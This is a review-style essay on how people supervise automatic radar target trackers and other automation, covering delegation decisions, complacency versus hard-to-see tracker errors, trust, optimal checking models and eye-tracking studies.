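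The second experiment adds little about misassociations. Its designers kept the targets' paths apart, so there were very few misassociations for people to notice. The test runs also had no feedback window.

### Predictable and erratic failures

The two experiments lowered reliability in different ways, which probably affected how people used the tracker. The first used small gates, which made failures predictable, so people could learn which targets to track themselves. In the second, a high threshold made failures erratic. People could see that the tracker failed often but couldn't predict which target it would drop next.

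Using the tracker for fewer targets can save clicks when it always fails on the same ones. Suppose a tracker with 60% reliability always follows the same three of five targets and never follows the other two. Someone who assigns it all five and keeps reassigning the failures needs 14 clicks per update, seven for each repair, while tracking those two manually takes only six.

Now suppose that the tracker has a 60% chance of following each target on each update. Assigning all five targets still takes 14 clicks on average, compared with 14.4 for keeping two by hand and 15 for updating all five by hand. There is no longer any reason to withhold particular targets, because the tracker would handle them as well as any others. Assigning everything also shortens the search, because signals that the tracker has matched disappear from the manual table.

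This rough calculation ignores scrolling, thinking time and misassociations, but it suggests that the steady use of the tracker in the second experiment may have been a sensible response to failures that were hard to predict and easy to see. The researchers had expected erratic failures to lead people to reject the tracker.

Their data fit this explanation reasonably well. In the first experiment, people gave the 53% tracker 55% of their targets and the 70% tracker 73%, and the tracker followed most of the targets it was given. In the second, people with eight targets gave the 60% tracker over 80% of them, and a larger share of these assignments failed. But the participants, scenarios and training also differed, so the change of method may not fully explain the results. People in the second experiment tracked by hand for three days before they saw the tracker, while those in the first saw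 it in their second session.

Whether people use automation can also depend on the effort of switching it on. McFadden and colleagues describe a helicopter simulation by Kirlik in which no participants used the autopilot as intended, to free themselves for a second task. Engaging it usually took longer than doing a piece of that task. In the tracking simulation, assigning a target to the tracker took two clicks, and each update on which the tracker followed the target saved three clicks.

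### Trust, self-confidence and the choice to delegate

In 1992 Lee and Moray proposed that people choose between automatic and manual control by weighing their trust in the automation against their confidence in their own ability. They based this model on operators running a simulated industrial process. The model implies that a person may reasonably hand work to automation they trust little if they trust themselves even less.

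McFadden and colleagues thought that this could explain their results. Few people could expect to track eight targets by hand, so even a poor tracker seemed better than none. The light users were also better at tracking by hand. With the useless tracker, they kept about 20% more targets updated than the heavy users did, so they may have felt less need for help. But the experiments measured skill and use, not trust or confidence, so the explanation works only if people who track well know that they do.

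Later research on other tasks casts doubt on this link. In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023), 50 people watched between five and twenty simulated ships to find the one that was hunting or shadowing their own. They could switch on an aid that highlighted suspicious ships. People's accuracy without the aid was practically unrelated to how often they used it (correlation of 0.007).

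Beliefs about ability better predicted the use of automation in another of Patton's experiments. About 150 students matched package codes and dispatched trucks, and could use an alert that told them when a truck was full. Those who never used the alert had much more confidence in themselves than trust in it, and this difference was smallest among those who always used it. The students performed worse on the hard version of the task than on the easy one, but rated themselves about as highly on both. People can therefore use self-confidence to decide how much help to accept and still misjudge how much they need.

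Students who had first done the task by hand were also more likely to choose the alert than those who had started with the alert. Three days of manual practice may therefore be one reason use was high in the second tracker experiment, although Patton's task involved no tracking and the effect was modest.

Difficulty affected use of the aid less than one might expect. In the ship experiment, people used the aid on 52% of trials with five ships and on 63% with twenty. That difference was significant, but the effect across all four numbers of ships was not. The aid's accuracy fell from 89% with five ships to 62% with twenty. People used it somewhat more when it was less accurate, probably because their own performance also got worse. This resembles what happened with eight targets and a poor tracker.

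Trust alone is a poor predictor of how much people use automation. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviews earlier studies of many kinds of automation and reports an average correlation of only 0.15 between trust and use, so trust accounted for about 2% of the differences in use between people. Patton and Wickens concluded that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more.

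In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 US Army aviators manage four simulated flight tasks at once, with automation available for each. The aviators used the automation about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable, and their trust ratings did not predict how much they used it. Using it for an additional 10% of the time was associated with a task score about one point higher, but the aviators did not feel that it reduced their workload.

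The experiment had only 17 pilots and five-minute trials, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. One of its four tasks was called "tracking", but this meant steering. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels of reliability were good enough for a busy pilot to accept. That explanation would also fit the results from the 17 people in the second tracker experiment, although reliability there covered a wider range, from 60% to 89%.

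McFadden and colleagues offer another explanation, that people kept control of the task. Participants decided which targets to assign to the tracker and could take any back. If it lost a target, they had the rest of the update to repair the error without penalty. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers admit they have little direct evidence for it, since everyone in their experiments had that control. A test would need a second group for whom the computer assigned the targets.

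### Handing targets to a perfect partner

More recent experiments isolate the decision to delegate by using a computer partner that never makes a mistake. *Offloading under cognitive load* (Wahn, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) used the multiple-object tracking task from psychology, with six targets among 19 identical objects that moved for 11 seconds. People chose how many of the six to follow. They gained a point for each target they identified correctly and lost one for each mistake. After 25 trials alone, they did 50 trials with a partner that followed whichever targets they had not chosen and added its points to a joint score.

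The 26 people in the first experiment chose to track an average of 3.42 targets alone and 2.68 with the partner, and their own accuracy rose from 94% to 97%. Nobody had told them that the partner was perfect. Another 26 people, who knew this, went from 3.35 targets to 2.19. This drop is larger, but the difference between the two groups in the number of targets they kept was not statistically significant.

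People therefore kept two or three targets that the computer would have followed without error. This lowered their joint score only slightly, to about 5.8 points per trial based on the averages from the first experiment, compared with 6 if they had handed over every target. Questionnaires on trust in automation and desire for control did not predict how much people delegated.

People may have kept some targets to avoid boredom, because anyone who handed over all six had nothing to do for 11 seconds. Wahn and Schmitz (2024) tested this with three new groups of 26 people in *A bonus task boosts people's willingness to offload cognition to an algorithm*. On any trial, people could hand over all six targets and instead solve a puzzle on paper, matching a drawn figure to a rotated copy. In two groups, participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer but would lose 5 euros from their basic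 pay if tracking accuracy fell below 90%.

People who did not know how good the computer partner was handed over all the tracking on 51% of trials, compared with 82% among those who knew it was perfect and 57% among those who knew this but earned nothing for the puzzles. When partial delegation is also counted, people handed over about 70% of their usual load when paid puzzles were available, compared with 28% in the earlier study. Many said that they wanted to avoid boredom or that they trusted the computer.

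The comparison with the earlier study is weaker than the comparison between the new groups because Wahn and Schmitz did not randomly assign people to the two studies, though they used the same room, equipment and experimenter. The result agrees with *Human–AI collaboration* (2026), which found that people playing a target-interception game preferred computer partners that left them a meaningful role.

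This may help explain why people in the tracking simulation handed over so much more of the tracking than people in the first Wahn study. With eight targets and the better tracker, they assigned over 96% of the targets to it. They were never idle, because they still had to find new targets and repair lost ones. Handing over a target gave them time for this work, much as it gave people time for the puzzles.

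The Wahn experiments measured delegation and provide almost no evidence about how well people detect errors, because the partner made none. It also revealed its choices only after the objects had stopped, so people had no drifting or exchanged markers to notice during the motion. In the follow-up, the puzzles were on paper, so anyone solving one had to look away from the screen. Handing over all six targets was the right choice for the joint score, but in the tracking simulation the people who handed over the most also left the most misassociations uncorrected.

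There is only a little evidence about whether people check the computer's tracking. In the first experiment, 19% of participants said they had tried to watch the targets they had given to the computer. They saw that it was accurate and stopped after a few trials, which was reasonable because it never made errors. Wahn and Schmitz propose a future study in which the computer does make errors. People might notice them and take their targets back, or they might stop checking before the first error and keep delegating.

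## Why operators miss a tracker's errors

With the best tracker in the 1998 experiments, people had about half the time in every update to spare, yet some left markers on the wrong targets. McFadden and colleagues blamed this mainly on a failure to monitor the tracker adequately. In a later briefing on the whole research programme, McFadden concluded instead that there was little sign of complacency and that operators missed the errors because they were hard to see. The difference matters in practice because giving operators a reason to check more can help if they check too little, but does little good if the display hides the errors.

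### Five steps from error to correction

To correct a tracker error, an operator has to look at the track, compare it with the new signals or with its past path, notice the mismatch, work out which target is which, and make the repair. The error remains if any step fails. An operator who managed each of these five steps four times out of five would correct only about a third of the errors.

The Canadian display flagged a lost target with an X, which made the early steps easy. The later steps were harder because the same X appeared whether the target had faded, turned out of the gate or left the display area, or the marker had been following noise all along. To find out which, the operator had to search the manual table for a signal in roughly the right place, but a target whose strength had fallen below 20 looked like noise in that table. Operators could also give up and remove a marker after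 failing several times to update it, which left a target that was still present with neither a marker nor a flag.

An operator can miss a swap much more easily, because nothing draws attention to the two markers. To check a marker, the operator has to open the tracker's table and match the bearings and distances there to positions on the display. According to McFadden and colleagues, people might spend several seconds comparing one marker with the signals. At four seconds each, checking eight markers would take 32 of the 40 seconds.

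The comparison would not expose the swap anyway, because each marker sits on a target's signal. In the first experiment, operators could tell from the tracker's score in the feedback window that something was wrong, but not which markers were wrong. They could identify the markers from a kink in the trail, where a marker had jumped to the other path, but only for at most four updates, or 160 seconds. The kink may also have been slight if the targets crossed at a shallow angle and similar speeds. A sudden change in signal strength could also indicate a swap, but the tables held only current values, so the operator would have had to remember the old ones.

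A marker that jumps to noise leaves better evidence of the error than a swap does. The target's real signal stays in the manual table, where the operator is already looking for new targets. The operator may mistake it for a new target and add a second marker, but this still puts the target back on the display. After a swap, no signal is left over and the number of markers is correct.

Repairing a swap also takes a lot of work. The "Associate" button accepted only an unused signal, so the operator had to release both markers before reassigning either one. If repairing a lost target takes seven clicks, repairing a swap takes about 18, compared with three for an ordinary manual update. The markers were plain circles without names, and after a swap each target still had one. Some people may have noticed a swap and decided it was not worth repairing. An experimenter who counts only uncorrected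 errors would record this choice as a failure to notice.

### The case for complacency

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, describes attention as the central factor in complacency. Beginners and experts both show complacency, and simple practice does not overcome it. The review links complacency to automation bias, the tendency to rely on an imperfect decision aid instead of examining the evidence oneself. This bias leads to errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they fail to act because the aid has not alerted them.

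The review covers many kinds of automation, but errors of omission have an obvious counterpart in tracking. An operator who has learned that an X means trouble may start to assume that a marker without one is correct. This habit works for lost targets, because the display flags every one of them, but it fails for swaps, which the display does not flag. The habit becomes more natural the more consistently the X marks lost targets.

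Some of the tracker results fit this explanation. Across the Canadian programme, people detected more weak targets as the tracker became more reliable, but McFadden reports that they appeared to get worse at detecting the tracker's errors. In the 1998 paper, heavy users of the tracker also accounted for most of the uncorrected errors. The paper concludes that only people who used the tracker extensively missed its errors, which is slightly too strong, because light users also left a few uncorrected.

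McFadden and colleagues considered another reason for the heavy users' errors. These users did worst without a working tracker, so they may not have understood as well how the targets were moving. If so, they could have looked at crossings as often as anyone else and still not realised that the markers had changed places. The experiment recorded people's clicks but not where they looked, so it cannot show which explanation is correct.

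### Errors that are hard to see

Six years later, *Factors affecting performance on target monitoring task employing an automatic tracker* (McFadden, Vimalachandran and Blackmore, 2004) examined most directly how far performance with a tracker resembles performance with more extensively studied types of automation. McFadden's briefing lists the paper as submitted for publication but does not tie any finding to it, so the results below can only be attributed to the programme in general. The briefing describes them in words, without figures.

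People were worst at detecting automation errors when they were busy with other work, such as finding new targets. Handing routine updating to the tracker seemed to improve their grasp of the situation, and they stayed involved because they still had to find the targets. They should also have had enough time to check the tracker, yet they did not catch more of its errors. McFadden suggests that they may have been concentrating on missed targets. They knew how many targets there were, but not when the tracker had made an error.

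This difference in knowledge gave people a reason to keep searching. Someone who sees six markers on a display that should have eight knows that two targets are missing, but has less reason to look again if all eight markers are there and two are swapped. On a real watch, nobody tells the operator how many ships are out there, so the experiments may have made searching more attractive than it would be at sea. But a search without a known total never ends, so it could take up even more of the operator's time.

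The finding that people missed errors when busy is weak evidence against complacency. McFadden describes complacent users as concentrating on a manual task at the expense of monitoring the automation. People who miss a swap while absorbed in finding new targets fit that description well. The finding does count against a different explanation, that operators are idle and their attention wanders because the tracker seems to need no help.

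Later experiments, in which the software also added new targets to the display, better support low visibility as the reason people miss swaps. With a highly reliable tracker, automating part of the search for targets had no effect on the detection of automation errors. It should have helped if the search had been all that kept people from noticing swaps. But operators still had other work, because the software added only signals above a set strength, and at the lower setting it also added noise that they had to remove. When people could choose the settings, most preferred to let the software handle the standard tracks while they looked for weak targets by hand, so the time that automation saved may have gone into a harder search.

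Low visibility is still the simpler explanation for why operators missed swaps in this simulation. The clearest sign of which markers were wrong disappeared within three minutes, and nothing drew the operator's attention to it before then. An operator could miss an error like that without trusting the tracker too much. The briefing's data do not rule out that operators also checked too little.

### Practice at tracking by hand

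If people miss errors because they do not understand the task well enough, experience of doing it by hand should help. McFadden notes that in studies of other automation, people with substantial manual experience detected more automation errors than people who had trained only on the automated system. McFadden and colleagues had recommended substantial manual training for this reason in 1998.

In one of the later Canadian studies, some people began with the manual task and others had the tracker from the start. The tracker group did better at first, mainly because they missed fewer targets. The software did much of the updating, which gave them time to work out ways of finding weak targets. The manual group developed the same strategies once they received the tracker, and the two groups did not differ consistently over the long term.

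This result concerns the combined performance of person and tracker, which depended heavily on how many targets were missed. McFadden's briefing does not report whether the manual group caught more swaps. Manual practice could have made people better at recognising a suspicious crossing without changing the overall score much, especially if crossings were rare. The study is good evidence that beginners can learn to search for weak targets with a tracker running, but it provides little evidence about whether manual training helps them detect the tracker's errors.

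Klein Associates predicted that automation would slow novices' learning because they would have less need to examine the data. In this task the opposite happened at first, because the tracker freed people to spend more time with the raw signals. They had to find every target in those signals before the tracker could follow it. A system that also finds the targets removes much of the need to examine the signals, so the prediction may still hold for the automated operations rooms the firm was reviewing.

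### How much checking is enough?

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who study how people supervise automated systems, objected to how researchers inferred complacency from missed failures. Nobody can watch everything at once, so even someone who divides their attention as well as possible will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. Researchers can therefore conclude that a person who missed a failure was complacent only if the person checked less often than the optimal rate, which requires working out that rate and measuring how often the person looked.

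An invented example shows how much an optimal checker can miss. Count the cost in target-updates, where one target-update means one target missing or wrong for one update. Suppose that checking all the markers takes time from the search and so leaves one new target undiscovered for one more update, at a cost of 1. A swap occurs once every 36 updates on average and makes two targets wrong until the next check, which always reveals it. If the operator checks every T updates, a swap lasts about T/2 updates, and the average cost per update is

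1/T + (1/36) × 2 × T/2 = 1/T + T/36

This is lowest when T is 6. Checking twice as often or half as often would raise it by a quarter. With 40-second updates, the best policy is to check every four minutes, and the average swap then lasts two minutes. A researcher who expected operators to correct every swap within one minute would count this ideal operator as failing on three swaps out of four.

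Suppose that a better tracker makes a quarter as many swaps. The best interval between checks doubles to eight minutes, and each swap lasts twice as long. Slower detection is the right response to rarer errors here, even though it looks like complacency. The example assumes that a check always reveals a swap, which is optimistic. If the evidence fades after 160 seconds, the operator has to check more often or accept that some swaps will become permanent.

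Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) built a benchmark of this kind in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. Their task was a flight simulation in which people did several things at once, one of them automated, so the results apply to trackers only by analogy. The model assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention and identified the best way to sample the displays. The best strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was.

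They then applied the model to previously reported data. People whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently, which on its own could suggest complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency usually grows as people gain experience of a system that seldom fails. Bagheri and Jamieson therefore concluded that complacency did not explain the poor monitoring. The improvement suggests that people were still learning how to share their attention among the tasks. It does not show that they reached the optimum, so they may still have neglected the automation somewhat.

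Their result also shows how much the judgment of whether people check too rarely depends on the model. In the invented example, people should check a more reliable tracker less often. In Bagheri and Jamieson's model, reliability doesn't affect how often people should check, so checking a more reliable system less often is a mistake. To choose between such benchmarks, a researcher must decide what operators give up to make a check and how much harm a late correction does. The 1998 instructions did not settle this for the tracker. Participants were told to detect and track eight targets as well as they could, and had to judge for themselves whether a swapped pair mattered as much as a missing ship.

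### How long an error lasts

The share of tracks that are wrong at any moment depends on how often errors start and how long they last. A simple model separates the two. Let p be the chance that a correct track goes wrong on a given update, and d the chance that someone corrects a wrong one. If w is the share of tracks that are wrong now, the share after the next update is

w(1 − d) + (1 − w)p

The share stops changing when new errors balance corrections, so that wd = (1 − w)p. This gives a long-run share of

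w = p / (p + d)

An error lasts 1/d updates on average. The table compares two invented cases with eight targets and 40-second updates. The last column assumes every track is correct at the start.

| Chance of error, p | Chance of correction, d | Average life of an error | New errors in 20 minutes | Long-run share wrong | Average share wrong over first 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.20 | 3 min 20 s | About 8 | 16.7% | 14.9% |
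| 0.01 | 0.05 | 13 min 20 s | About 2 | 16.7% | 9.3% |

The tracker in the second row makes a quarter as many errors, but people are also a quarter as likely to correct each one, so the long-run share of wrong tracks is the same. That percentage therefore cannot distinguish these situations. For the 1998 misassociations, the number of new errors and how long each lasted would have been more informative. As the last column shows, a 20-minute run ends before slowly corrected errors have built up, so short experiments make them look less serious than they would be on a long watch.

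Whether an error gets corrected depends on the tracker as well as the operator's watchfulness. McFadden observed that errors tended to persist with the more consistent tracker unless the participant noticed them. A less consistent tracker eventually drops the wrong target too, which puts an X in the marker and brings the operator back to it. In the experiments with automatic detection, people did slightly better overall with a moderately reliable tracker and a low detection threshold, but their workload was significantly higher. McFadden attributes the better performance partly to the correction of automation errors.

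To see how large this effect could be in the model, suppose an operator has a 3% chance of noticing a wrong track unaided on each update, and makes the right repair half the time when the tracker drops it. If the tracker drops a wrong track on 40% of updates, d is 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.40 × 0.5, or about 0.22, and errors last 4.5 updates on average. If it drops one on only 11% of updates, d is 0.08 and errors last 12 updates. The operator is equally watchful in both cases, but errors last nearly three times as long with the more consistent tracker. Worse detection with a more reliable tracker is therefore poor evidence of complacency unless the researcher separates errors that people noticed themselves from those that an X brought to their attention.

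A repair rate of one half may be an overestimate for swaps. When the tracker drops a marker that has been following the wrong target, the nearest unused signal usually belongs to that target. An operator who no longer remembers the crossing will probably put the marker back on that target.

The model also assumes that an old error is as easy to correct as a new one, but on the Canadian display old errors were harder to correct. Suppose that the operator has a 20% chance of noticing a swap on each of the four updates while the kink is visible, and no chance afterwards. Then 41% of swaps (0.8 to the fourth power) remain for the rest of the run, unless the tracker undoes them. If the chance stayed at 20% on every update, only about one in a thousand would survive 30 updates. So when an error lasts for ten minutes, the operator may not have neglected it for that long, because they may have had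 less than three minutes in which to see which markers were wrong.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

To tell complacency from low visibility, a researcher would need to record when each error began, whether the operator looked at either marker while the evidence was on the screen, and what the operator then did. Clicks can show a correction, but not a look that didn't lead to one. If people hardly ever look at markers that have just crossed, and a cost model shows that they should, complacency is a good explanation. If they look at the crossing and still leave the markers alone, either the error is hard to recognise or they do not think it is worth correcting. The researcher could separate these two explanations by paying people to keep each target's identity correct.

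In a more direct test, the experimenter would freeze the display at different times after a crossing, point to the two markers and ask whether they have swapped places, so participants would not have to decide where to look. People who answer correctly when asked, but miss the same swaps during the task, are not looking at the right markers at the right time. If they can only guess, the display does not contain enough evidence, and more frequent checks would not help. On the Canadian display, accuracy should fall sharply once the trail no longer shows the crossing.

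The experimenter could also vary the tracker's error rate while keeping the errors' appearance the same. If operators are complacent, they should look less often as errors become rarer, and less often than is optimal. If they miss errors only because the errors are hard to see, they should still look often enough, and a look at a swap should reveal it about as often as before. Adding a warning to suspicious crossings would not distinguish the two explanations, because a warning both makes the error easier to see and shows an inattentive operator where to look.

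## Attention to the tracker's output and to the raw scene

The 1998 experiments recorded participants' clicks but not where they looked, which eye tracking can partly show. The main eye-movement studies of automation used simulated flying, air traffic control and similar monitoring tasks, so their results apply to target trackers only by analogy.

### What a researcher can measure

Researchers usually divide the screen into areas, such as a map or a set of gauges, and calculate the share of time that a person's gaze spends in each. This share doesn't show how often the person looks. An operator who looks at the marker trails for four seconds in every 40-second update and one who looks for one minute in every ten both give the trails 10% of their gaze. A swap's kink can stay on the Canadian display for 160 seconds, so the first operator would always look during that time, while the second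 would miss nearly two thirds of the kinks. A study of tracker supervision therefore needs to measure the time between looks as well as the share of gaze, and the delay before the first look after a flagged error.

Requests for hidden data are better evidence of checking. Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, had 12 people supervise a simulated system that classified satellite data as showing troop movements or not. The system was right 67% or 84% of the time, depending on the session. People could either accept a classification without seeing the data or press a button to see three pieces of it and then agree or disagree. In the Canadian simulation, a log of how often people opened the tracker's table would give an upper limit on how often they compared its markers with the signals.

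Even requests for data are an ambiguous measure of trust. Rindfuss and colleagues warn that gaze and clicks also depend on workload, fatigue and how well the person understands the situation. Their participants had a second task, choosing places on a map for the satellites to photograph, so someone who opened no images may have trusted the system or may have been busy with the map.

Researchers also need to know whether operators recognise an error when they look at it. Operators who correct 40% of errors may look at 40% and recognise every one, or look at 80% and recognise half.

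This is harder to establish when the marker overlaps the target. An operator looking at a box in a video may be reading the label, confirming that the box is still moving, or comparing the person's coat with the one they remember. Only the comparison can reveal a swap, but the eye tracker records the same position in all three cases. People can also attend to something without looking straight at it. A researcher could show the raw video in a separate window, which would make looks at it easy to identify but would also change the task. Or they could introduce swaps on purpose and measure how often people who looked at the markers noticed the swaps.

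### The SEEV model

The SEEV model, developed by the psychologist Christopher Wickens and colleagues, predicts how people divide their attention between areas of a display. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, a study of people watching several robots, list its four factors. Salience is how much an area stands out. Effort is the work of moving attention to it. Expectancy is how likely the person thinks an event is there, and value is how much it matters to see that event. A simple version gives each area a score:

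score = salience − effort + (expectancy × value)

The last term, the expected return from looking, is the product of two factors, so an area where nothing ever happens offers no return, no matter how serious an event there would be. Some versions of the model add the factors instead.

This example applies the formula to an operator who divides their gaze between a tracker panel and a raw video window. All the numbers are invented. Each area's share of gaze is its score divided by the sum of the two scores. Expectancy is the number of useful events in ten minutes, which for the video window are tracker errors that the panel does not show. A less reliable tracker makes four such errors in that time, and a more reliable one makes one.

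| Tracker | Area | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Score | Share of gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less reliable | Tracker panel | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 48% |
| Less reliable | Raw video | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 11 | 52% |
| More reliable | Tracker panel | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 83% |
| More reliable | Raw video | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 17% |

With the better tracker, the expected return from the video falls from 12 to 3, and its share of gaze falls from 52% to 17%. Most of this fall is a reasonable response to having fewer errors to find, because an operator guided by expected return alone would reduce the video's share from 60% to 27%. The rest comes from the panel's bright markers and the effort of turning to the video. Together, these lower the video's share by 8 percentage points with the worse tracker and 11 with the better one. The 11-point reduction is more than a third of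 the 27% share that expected return alone would justify.

The fall is smaller if the operator also uses the video to find targets that the tracker has never picked up. If two of these appear every ten minutes with either tracker, the video's expectancy falls from 6 to 3 and its share of gaze from 63% to 44%. Searching for new targets therefore keeps an operator looking at the raw scene even when the tracker rarely loses a target.

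Expectancy depends on what the operator believes, and operators learn about errors mainly by noticing them. An operator who notices only one error in four will expect the worse tracker to make one error every ten minutes. The model then predicts that they will give the video 17% of their gaze, the same as with the better tracker. Unflagged errors can therefore reduce the checking that would reveal them. An operator may respond sensibly to the error rate they expect and still look at the video too little because that rate is too low.

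### Alerts and gauges in simulated drone flights

*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) measured how an alarm's errors change where people look. Thirty-nine student pilots flew a simulated drone, inspected targets through its camera and looked for small camouflaged objects along the way. They also had to watch gauges for ten system failures, each lasting 30 seconds.

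One group had no alarm, and another had an alarm that sounded at every failure. Two other groups had an alarm that was 60% reliable. In one of these groups it gave three false alarms and missed one failure, and in the other it missed three failures and gave one false alarm. The experimenters told the pilots in these two groups that the alarm was imperfect and which error to expect more often.

In the table, the shares of gaze come from quiet periods, and the other figures come from periods when the pilot was busy examining the camera image. The time to first look is measured from the alarm, or from the failure in the group with no alarm.

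| Alarm | Gaze on camera image | Gaze on gauges | Time to first look | Failures detected | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 13.0% | 19 s | 92% | 11.5 s |
| Perfect | 58.7% | 5.7% | 4.5 s | 100% | 4.8 s |
| Mostly false alarms | 56.4% | 11.3% | 16 s | 42% | 23.3 s |
| Mostly missed failures | 45.5% | 18.6% | 4 s | 58% | 14.8 s |

A perfect alarm more than halved the time pilots spent looking at the gauges. Pilots whose alarm often missed failures looked at the gauges most, even more than pilots with no alarm. Expectancy predicts this, because a silent alarm guaranteed normal gauges for pilots with the perfect alarm but not for pilots whose alarm missed failures.

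Wickens and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing reliance from compliance. Operators who rely on an alarm do not check the raw data while it is silent, and operators who comply with it turn to the data quickly when it sounds. Missed failures reduced reliance, while false alarms reduced compliance and delayed the first look at the raw data to 16 seconds. On the Canadian display, an X corresponds to an alarm and a swap to a missed failure.

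Two findings suggest that false alarms also made pilots more suspicious in general. Pilots who got false alarms looked at the gauges about as much as pilots with no alarm, even though their alarm caught nearly every failure. They also seem to have checked the gauges for longer after an alarm. They responded about 18 seconds later than pilots with a perfect alarm but first looked only 11.5 seconds later, which leaves about seven seconds for extra checking. This estimate is rough because the two averages may cover different events. In the group with no alarm, the average first look came later than the average response, which would be impossible if both averages covered the same failures.

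The study is less informative about whether extra looking improves detection. Wickens and colleagues say that the extra attention to the gauges brought no improvement, but they report shares of gaze only for quiet periods, when every group detected every failure and so could not have improved. Detection was poor only when pilots were busy, and they may have divided their gaze differently then.

The results for the camera image are clearer evidence that looking more does not ensure better detection. In quiet periods, pilots with a perfect alarm looked at the image more than pilots without an alarm, but they found 82% of the camouflaged objects, while pilots without an alarm found 89%. Pilots whose alarm often missed failures found 61%. These differences were at best marginally significant.

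The gaze results are also less certain than the table suggests. The reported statistics imply that most analyses used about 30 pilots, or seven or eight per group. The shares for the four parts of the screen add up to more than 100% in every group, so they are more useful for comparing groups than as exact amounts. A perfect alarm had a strong effect on how much pilots looked at the gauges, but the extra looking by pilots whose alarm missed failures was significant only on a one-sided test.

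This task closely resembled supervising a tracker in one respect, because checking the automation's work took time away from a visual search. It also separated raw data from automation output better than most tracking displays do, because the alarm was a sound and any look at the gauges was a look at raw data. But the gauges stayed in one place and showed a failure directly, whereas a tracker operator has to work out which target each marker should be following.

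### Radar displays and several automated systems

Air traffic control is closer to tracker supervision, because controllers watch labelled symbols move across a radar display. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced controllers with an aid that warned of aircraft on conflicting courses. The aid improved performance and reduced mental workload when it was reliable, but when it was imperfect, even these experienced controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict without it.

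The analogy is still limited. The aid predicted where correctly identified aircraft would go, so it could not swap their identities. A controller can also find a conflict the aid missed by comparing the two aircraft's current courses, but that comparison would not reveal a swap.

Automation can draw attention away from a person's own search even when it makes no mistakes. In *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014) used eye tracking in the field to investigate cases in 2011 and 2012 when aircraft over Sweden came too close together. The conflict detection tool had worked as designed. The researchers suggest that controllers may face a trade-off between scanning for conflicts themselves and examining those the tool presents, but describe the issue as far from resolved. In the second 1998 experiment, repairing flagged errors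 probably reduced the search for targets in a similar way.

When people supervise several automated displays, SEEV predicts that they will look most at the least reliable one, all else being equal. *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) tested 96 people with three displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. Participants divided their gaze about equally among the three throughout the experiment, and how well they detected failures varied little with reliability. They failed to detect the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and did worse under high workload.

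The study's explanation for the even division of gaze is system-wide trust, meaning that people form one level of trust for the whole system instead of judging each part. Alternatively, people may not have learned which display was least reliable. Either way, dividing gaze evenly would be a problem on tracking displays, where the risk of error differs between markers and changes over time. If two of eight markers are about to cross, an operator who looks at all eight equally gives those two only a quarter of their looks. Tracker operators may do better than this, because they can see a crossing coming, whereas an unreliable display may look like any other.

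### Does trust determine where people look?

The best-known result on trust and workload depends on people watching automation less when they trust it less, although the opposite seems more obvious. In *Automation trust and attention allocation in multitasking workspace* (Karpinsky, Chancey and colleagues, 2018), students steered a drifting target back to the centre of the screen while monitoring gauges with the help of a warning light that was right 70% of the time. When the steering became harder, the students looked at the monitoring display less and reported less trust in the warning light, although its reliability had not changed.

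Karpinsky and colleagues then tested whether trust explained the effect of load on attention. In a mediation analysis, the part of the effect that passes through trust is

a × b

where a is the change in trust caused by the heavier load, and b is the change in gaze associated with one more unit of trust when load is held constant. In the first experiment, the analysis indicated that trust mediated the effect. The second experiment did not replicate this.

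Load lowered trust, so a is negative. The loss of trust can therefore explain the fall in looking only if b is positive, meaning that people who trust the automation more also look at it more.

Later studies suggest that b is more likely to be negative. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments and found that people who trusted the automation's performance more looked at the automated task less. Trust based on understanding how the automation works, or on its designers' intentions, had no such relationship. *Automation to Autonomy* (Sato, Chancey and Yamani, 2025) followed 75 people over three sessions. As their trust in the system's performance rose, they looked at the monitored task less.

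If b is negative, a loss of trust under heavy load should make people look more, but the students looked less. The correlation in the meta-analysis may also reflect differences in load, so it is not quite the same quantity as b and does not refute the first experiment. But together with the failed replication, it leaves little support for the idea that load reduces attention by reducing trust.

Load can also reduce attention without changing trust. Sato, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust*, analysed data from 34 people doing a similar task. They gave some a demanding target for steering accuracy and let others steer less accurately than they had during practice. Harder steering reduced the share of gaze on the monitored display from 13% to 11%. The demanding target also reduced this share, which was 10% in that group and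 14% in the other.

In the group with the lenient target, harder steering lowered trust in the system's performance from 45.5 to 40.4 on a scale with a maximum of 60, while in the group with the demanding target, trust stayed at 42.8. Sato and colleagues found no clear evidence that harder steering affected gaze differently in the two groups, although their data could not rule out a difference. The simplest explanation for the effect on gaze is that harder steering needed more looks, which left fewer for everything else.

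In an earlier experiment, *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk*, Sato, Yamani and colleagues (2019) told some participants that they would have to repeat the experiment if they did badly. Under the heavier load, average trust in the system's performance rose slightly in this group and fell in the other. The share of gaze on the monitored display did not clearly change in either group. This is only a weak test, because the participants did not find the heavier load any more demanding.

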